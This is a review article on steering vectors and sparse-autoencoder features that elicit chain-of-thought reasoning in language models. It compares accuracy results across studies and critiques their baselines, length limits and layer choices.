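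Ma and colleagues then tested features from several Gemma models and a distilled DeepSeek model. In each set-up, they took the 100 features that best separated worked solutions from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active. For 248 of the remaining features, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write text without reasoning that would activate the feature, and paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature stopped activating. None of the 248 passed. The test is severe, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and even a real reasoning feature might fail on some of them. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that several features together represent reasoning.

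Their candidates came from comparing different texts, while He and colleagues compared two prompts for the same question before the model had written anything, so the result doesn't directly refute He and colleagues. But it does suggest another reading of the shift to "Let". Feature 8629 may do little more than make that word likely, after which the model continues as it would after any such opening. On either reading, the model already had the ability to solve the problem. A simple test to distinguish the two would be to start an unsteered reply with "Let" and see whether accuracy rises as much.

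Ma and colleagues also boosted three features, one at a time, in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, so the two lowest scores suggest that steering damaged the replies themselves.

### Replies that may have been cut short

Qwen's own GPQA score with a CoT prompt, 18.8%, is below 25% too, most likely because a length limit stopped it before it reached an answer. Its replies averaged 510 tokens. If the limit was 512 tokens, a common setting, nearly every reply ran into it. Qwen's CoT prompt turns on its thinking mode, which tends to produce long replies. When He and colleagues ran the same benchmark on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, its CoT replies averaged 3,573 tokens and it scored 42.9%.

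The same limit may have lowered Qwen's GSM8K score of 61.1%, which is poor for this model. Dutta and colleagues got 65.6% from Qwen3 4B on GSM-Plus, the altered version of those problems, without steering or a CoT prompt. Steered replies averaged 141 tokens, so they would rarely have reached the limit. If Qwen could score 90% with room to finish, steering would have recovered 46% of the gap, not 96%. Suppression lengthened the GSM8K replies further, to 479 tokens, so unfinished replies may also explain part of that drop.

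He and colleagues describe steering as "comparable to CoT". For Qwen on GSM8K, the CoT score used for comparison may be low because replies were often cut off. On the logic task, where a CoT score of 98.8% shows that nearly all replies finished, steering closed only a third of the gap between direct answering and CoT. Llama's CoT score looks sound, and steering with the SAE feature fell 6 points short of it, or 3.6 standard errors. The claim holds up best for the distilled DeepSeek model. Steering raised its score from 36.8% to 74.8% on GSM8K, against 77.4% with CoT, and from 41.6% to 96.4% on the logic task, against 98.4%. Its steered GSM8K replies were almost as long as its CoT replies.

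### Steering without a direct-answer prompt

Belitsky and colleagues tested activation steering from a more ordinary starting point, as a comparison for their own method of editing the stored record of the input. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.3% with neither steering nor a CoT prompt and 77.6% with the prompt, which left almost no gap for steering to close, and it scored 76.5% with steering. Across six small models and four benchmarks, steering beat the unsteered model in 11 of 24 cases, about as many as expected if it had no effect.

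The clearest exception was Qwen2 0.5B on GSM8K. A CoT prompt raised its score from 17.4% to 24.9%, and steering raised it to 23.8%, or 85% of the prompt's gain. Steering can sometimes help where a CoT prompt does, but three of the other five models did slightly worse on GSM8K with steering, and a fourth lost two points.

These scores also make it less likely that Zhang and Viteri's Llama model had about 14 points to gain from a CoT prompt. That guess was based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which Belitsky and colleagues found a gap of only 1.2 points.

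### A direction for each question

An averaged vector and an SAE feature both steer every question in the same direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, gave each question its own direction. They inserted activations from the model's chain of thought one at a time into the direct-answer prompt and noted which ones led to the correct answer. They built the question's direction from the successes and failures, then rotated the prompt's last activation towards it once, before the model began its reply.

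Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with CoT. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with CoT. Both steered models used about a tenth as many tokens as they did with CoT. But building the direction requires both the correct answer and a chain of thought for the question, so the method can't help when the answer is unknown. The direction may also contain part of the answer, which would leave the model less to work out.

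## Trained vectors and what they add

Researchers can also train a steering vector by adjusting its entries until the steered model does better on some objective. In *CoT Vectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a trained vector with one made by averaging. They call Zhang and Viteri's study "preliminary" and object that it used only a conventional extraction method and that its analysis was superficial.

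### Extracted and learned vectors

Li and colleagues begin with some algebra about attention. When a model gives its answer after a CoT, each answer token draws on the question, the CoT and the answer so far. The output of one attention head is a weighted average over these tokens, so the part due to the CoT can stand on its own:

output with CoT = s + μ · (c − s)

Here s is the head's output without the CoT, c is its output if it attended only to the CoT, and μ is the fraction of its attention that goes to the CoT. If s is (2, 0), c is (4, 2) and μ is 0.5, the CoT adds μ(c − s) = (1, 1). For a single head and token, reading a CoT is therefore exactly equivalent to adding a vector. That vector depends on the question, but Li and colleagues hypothesise that questions of the same type have similar vectors, and that their average will therefore work on new questions.

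To get this average, they took questions with written solutions, usually 3,000 from a benchmark's training set. The model processed each correct answer twice, once after the solution and once straight after the question. The extracted vector is the mean difference between the activations at the answer tokens:

v = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/|Aᵢ|) · Σₐ [h(a, with CoT) − h(a, without CoT)]

N is the number of questions, and |Aᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. This recipe contrasts the presence and absence of an actual chain of thought, whereas Zhang and Viteri contrasted two instructions.

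The learned vector comes from the same two runs, which Li and colleagues call the teacher and student paths. The teacher path contains the question, the CoT and the answer. The student path leaves out the CoT, and the vector is there to make up for it. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the vector, so as to minimise

L = L_align + λ · L_CE

L_align measures how far the student's activations at the answer tokens are from the teacher's, and L_CE is high when the student gives the correct answer a low probability. λ is 0.5. The alignment term contributes more to accuracy than L_CE. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.5% with a vector trained on both terms, 82.9% with alignment alone and 78.4% with L_CE alone.

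Each vector comes from activations at answer tokens, but at test time Li and colleagues add it at every step while the model writes out its reasoning.

### Gains beyond a CoT prompt

Both the baseline and the steered runs in these tests use a CoT prompt ("Please reason step by step"). The scores therefore measure what a vector adds once the model is reasoning, not whether the vector can start the reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a more difficult version of MMLU), and an easier and a harder part of the MATH competition problems.

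| Model | CoT prompt | With extracted vector | With learned vector | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.4 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 56.0 |

LoRA is a common, lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices alongside the model's weights. Here it trained 10 to 14 million numbers, while the learned vector has about 4,000.

With 1,000 test questions per benchmark, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about one point. Qwen's gain of 4.0 points with the learned vector is much larger than sampling error would explain, though more than half of it comes from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 74.6% to 83.5%. Llama's gain of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

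The extracted vectors' gains are weaker evidence than they look, because Li and colleagues tried every layer on the test questions and reported the best one for each benchmark. Qwen has 28 layers, and the best of 28 scores would probably beat the baseline by about two points even if the vectors did nothing useful. Averaged over all layers, the extracted vectors scored below the baseline. The learned vectors beat the baseline at nearly every layer and usually did best in the first few, so picking the best layer matters less for their results.

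Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's larger gain to more orderly internal representations. A simpler explanation is that this version of Qwen has had no instruction tuning and sometimes fails to finish its answers. In one of their examples, the unsteered model repeatedly counts the same auction bids, while both steered versions solve the problem. Replies were also limited to 512 tokens, so a vector that made them more direct could raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

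### Why middle layers failed

On GSM8K, Qwen scored 78.2% with a vector extracted and injected at layer 6, but only 66.3% with one extracted and injected at layer 14, eight points below the baseline. Li and colleagues then swapped the injection layers to test whether the layer or the vector caused the drop. Injecting the layer-6 vector at layer 14 gave 75.3%, while injecting the layer-14 vector at layer 6 gave 63.8%, so the vector was the cause. The researchers argue that activations in the middle layers vary too much from question to question for an average to capture anything common to them.

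Their other results complicate this account. Injecting at layer 15, right next to layer 14, gave 77.6%, though it should have failed too if the middle of the model were unsuitable as a whole. Injecting at layers 3, 7 and 15 together gave 80.1%, while injecting at layers 8 and 14 together gave 45.1%.

Zhang and Viteri also steered at middle layers, but they searched over layers and coefficients to choose them, so they could have found a good layer among bad ones. Li and colleagues used a fixed coefficient of 1 in their main tests. They also tried values down to 0.2 at layer 17 on the harder MATH problems, and none beat the baseline, so a smaller coefficient might not have helped.

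The difference in contrasts seems a more likely reason. An instruction such as "answer step by step" is the same for every question and may shift every activation in a similar way. Written solutions vary by question, so the difference they make at the answer tokens includes each solution's particular numbers and operations. Zhang and Viteri's models also received no CoT prompt, so a vector could help them just by starting a chain of thought. The same vector might disrupt a model that is already reasoning.

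In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) steered the middle layer of Mistral 7B Instruct with a vector derived by comparing activations from successful reasoning with activations from wrong answers or random strings. The vector helped on GSM8K only with a negative coefficient. The sign may mean little, because they used principal component analysis, which finds an axis without determining which end is positive.

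### Vectors in base models

Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, often with worked solutions. A steering vector might therefore work only because this training has already linked reasoning to some internal signal. Researchers can test this with base models, which have been trained only to predict text.

Earlier in 2024, before Zhang and Viteri's paper, Mack and Turner found a CoT vector in Qwen-1.8B-Base without looking for one (*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*). Their method adds a vector of fixed size at an early layer and adjusts its direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The objective doesn't include correct answers or a description of the desired behaviour. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the experimenter then reads what the model writes with each one.

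Thirty-two vectors were trained on a single prompt that showed one arithmetic problem with a direct answer, then asked for a × b where a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. Seven of the vectors made the model reason in steps. With one of them, the model first repeated the example's answer, 80, then offered to explain it, worked out that a = 11 and b = 9, and arrived at 99. On the same problem with other numbers, this vector raised accuracy from 11% to 63%.

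Mack and Turner give no accuracy for the other six, and the task is very narrow. Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that a vector can trigger an existing ability. Nothing in the training rewarded correct arithmetic or reasoning, so the model must have learned both in pretraining. Mack and Turner also report that random vectors of the same size typically only rephrased the reply.

Wang, Ma and Xu (2025), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, steer base models by adjusting each activation separately instead of adding a fixed vector. They change the activation until a classifier labels it as typical of CoT, with a penalty for moving it too far. This raised base Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K from 11.3% to 18.2%, while simpler steering methods reached 13.4% to 16.8%.

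### Training by reinforcement learning

Training vectors on the correctness of the final answer produced much larger gains. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector to the residual stream at the end of every layer, froze all the original weights, and trained the vectors with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if it has the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise. Training changes the vectors to make the rewarded solutions more probable. For comparison, Sinii and colleagues also trained all the model's weights in the same way.

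The table shows accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same benchmark. Here the share recovered is relative to full fine-tuning instead of a CoT prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Untrained | Trained vectors | Full fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 94% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 92% |
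| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92% |

The scores near zero understate the base models' ability, because a correct answer outside a box earns no credit and a base model has little reason to use one. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the replies and found that, untrained, Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 51.9% of GSM8K problems and Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.6%. Much of the apparent jump from 1% to 70% therefore probably came from formatting. With these higher baselines, the vectors would still have recovered about 80% of the gain from full fine-tuning in both models, though the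 prompts and grading differed between the studies.

Sinii and colleagues take their results as evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens skills a base model already has. They acknowledge that this interpretation assumes a steering vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones. Their scores don't test that assumption, but the small size of the change makes it plausible. They added only about 130,000 parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, an increase of 0.0016%. The added parameters are also the same for every problem, so the original weights must still do the calculations.

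### The opening word and the rest of the reply

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time. They averaged accuracy over six sets of difficult maths problems. The models picked each token partly at random, except where noted in the table.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 11.7 |
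| Untrained, always picking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector at layer 14 only | 40.0 | 24.0 |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, layer 14 was one of the best places for a trained vector, but Li and colleagues' extracted vector did very badly at that layer in the same model. (The two teams used different benchmarks and may number the layers differently.) The middle layers evidently contain a useful direction that averaging at the answer tokens did not recover.

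Always picking the most likely token, without a vector or any training, closed two-thirds of the gap between Llama's untrained score and its score after full fine-tuning. Training therefore worked partly by making the model's choice of tokens less random.

A vector at Qwen's last layer raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from full fine-tuning. With no later layer to process it, the vector acts directly on the probabilities of the next token. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first token of the reply. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the unsteered model's replies, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the last-layer vector had a smaller effect and favoured "Step". Starting the reply with "Step" also helped, and when the model always picked the most likely token, this helped more than the vector did.

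This makes it more likely that He and colleagues' feature 8629 also works largely through its opening word, "Let". But a first word can't explain everything that trained vectors do. Qwen gained 26 points with the layer-14 vector and 15 with the last-layer vector. A vector at the second-to-last layer also favoured "To", but later in the reply it made the model prefer words such as "calculations" to "solution", which may keep the model from stopping too early.

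Vectors trained on one model often work in closely related models too. Those trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the Instruct version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. However, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

Two other teams have transferred CoT vectors to models that process images as well as text. Zhan, Tang and colleagues (*L2V-CoT*) took an averaged difference vector from a text model, filtered and resized it, and used it to raise the average score of LLaVA, an image-and-text model, from 27.0% to 31.6%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*VisCoT-Steer*, 2026) used one vector to locate the relevant part of an image and another to reason about it, and beat the strongest earlier transfer method by 1.86 points on average.

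### Steering at selected moments

Venhoff and colleagues compared base models with "thinking models", which are trained further to write long chains of thought. They studied nine pairs. Four of the thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, four were distilled (trained on R1's solutions), and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

For each pair, Venhoff and colleagues used a very small SAE to sort the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 types of reasoning step. They then trained one vector per type to push the base model towards the token the thinking model would write next. At test time, both models process the same text, and the base model writes the reply. Where the two would choose different tokens, the SAE identifies the type of step from the thinking model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model.

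Averaged over three maths benchmarks, this recovered about 76% of the gap between base and thinking model for the models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for the distilled ones. (The 11% appears to include QwQ-32B. The four purely distilled models average 8.5% in the published scores.) The difference is clearest where both thinking models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5 32B:

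| Benchmark and training of the thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| GSM8K, distillation | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| MATH-500, reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| MATH-500, distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

The directions of the vectors mattered. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, random vectors of the same size made the base model worse. With the real vectors, choosing the type of step at random cut the share recovered from about 77% to 20–28%.

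Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning has good support, since steering affected only 5 to 12% of tokens in these pairs and the base model generated the rest without it. But the thinking model determined when to steer and in which direction, so the base model could perform the individual steps but needed some help with when to use them.

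An averaged difference vector like Zhang and Viteri's doesn't supply the judgement of which step to take next, because it pushes the model's activations in the same direction for every problem. When such a vector works, the model must already be able to choose its next step as well as carry it out. It is reasonable to expect this of instruction-tuned models on school maths, but less so of base models on competition problems.

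The low figure for distilled models is harder to interpret. Successful steering shows that the base model already had the ability, but, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, a poor vector can fail even when the ability is there. Distilled models also imitate another model's style, and their pairs needed steering at 12 to 24% of tokens, so a handful of vectors had to account for more differences, some of which may have been unrelated to reasoning. The share recovered rose with size, from −3% on GSM8K for the smallest distilled pair to 32% for the largest. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models can already perform more of the steps that distillation teaches.
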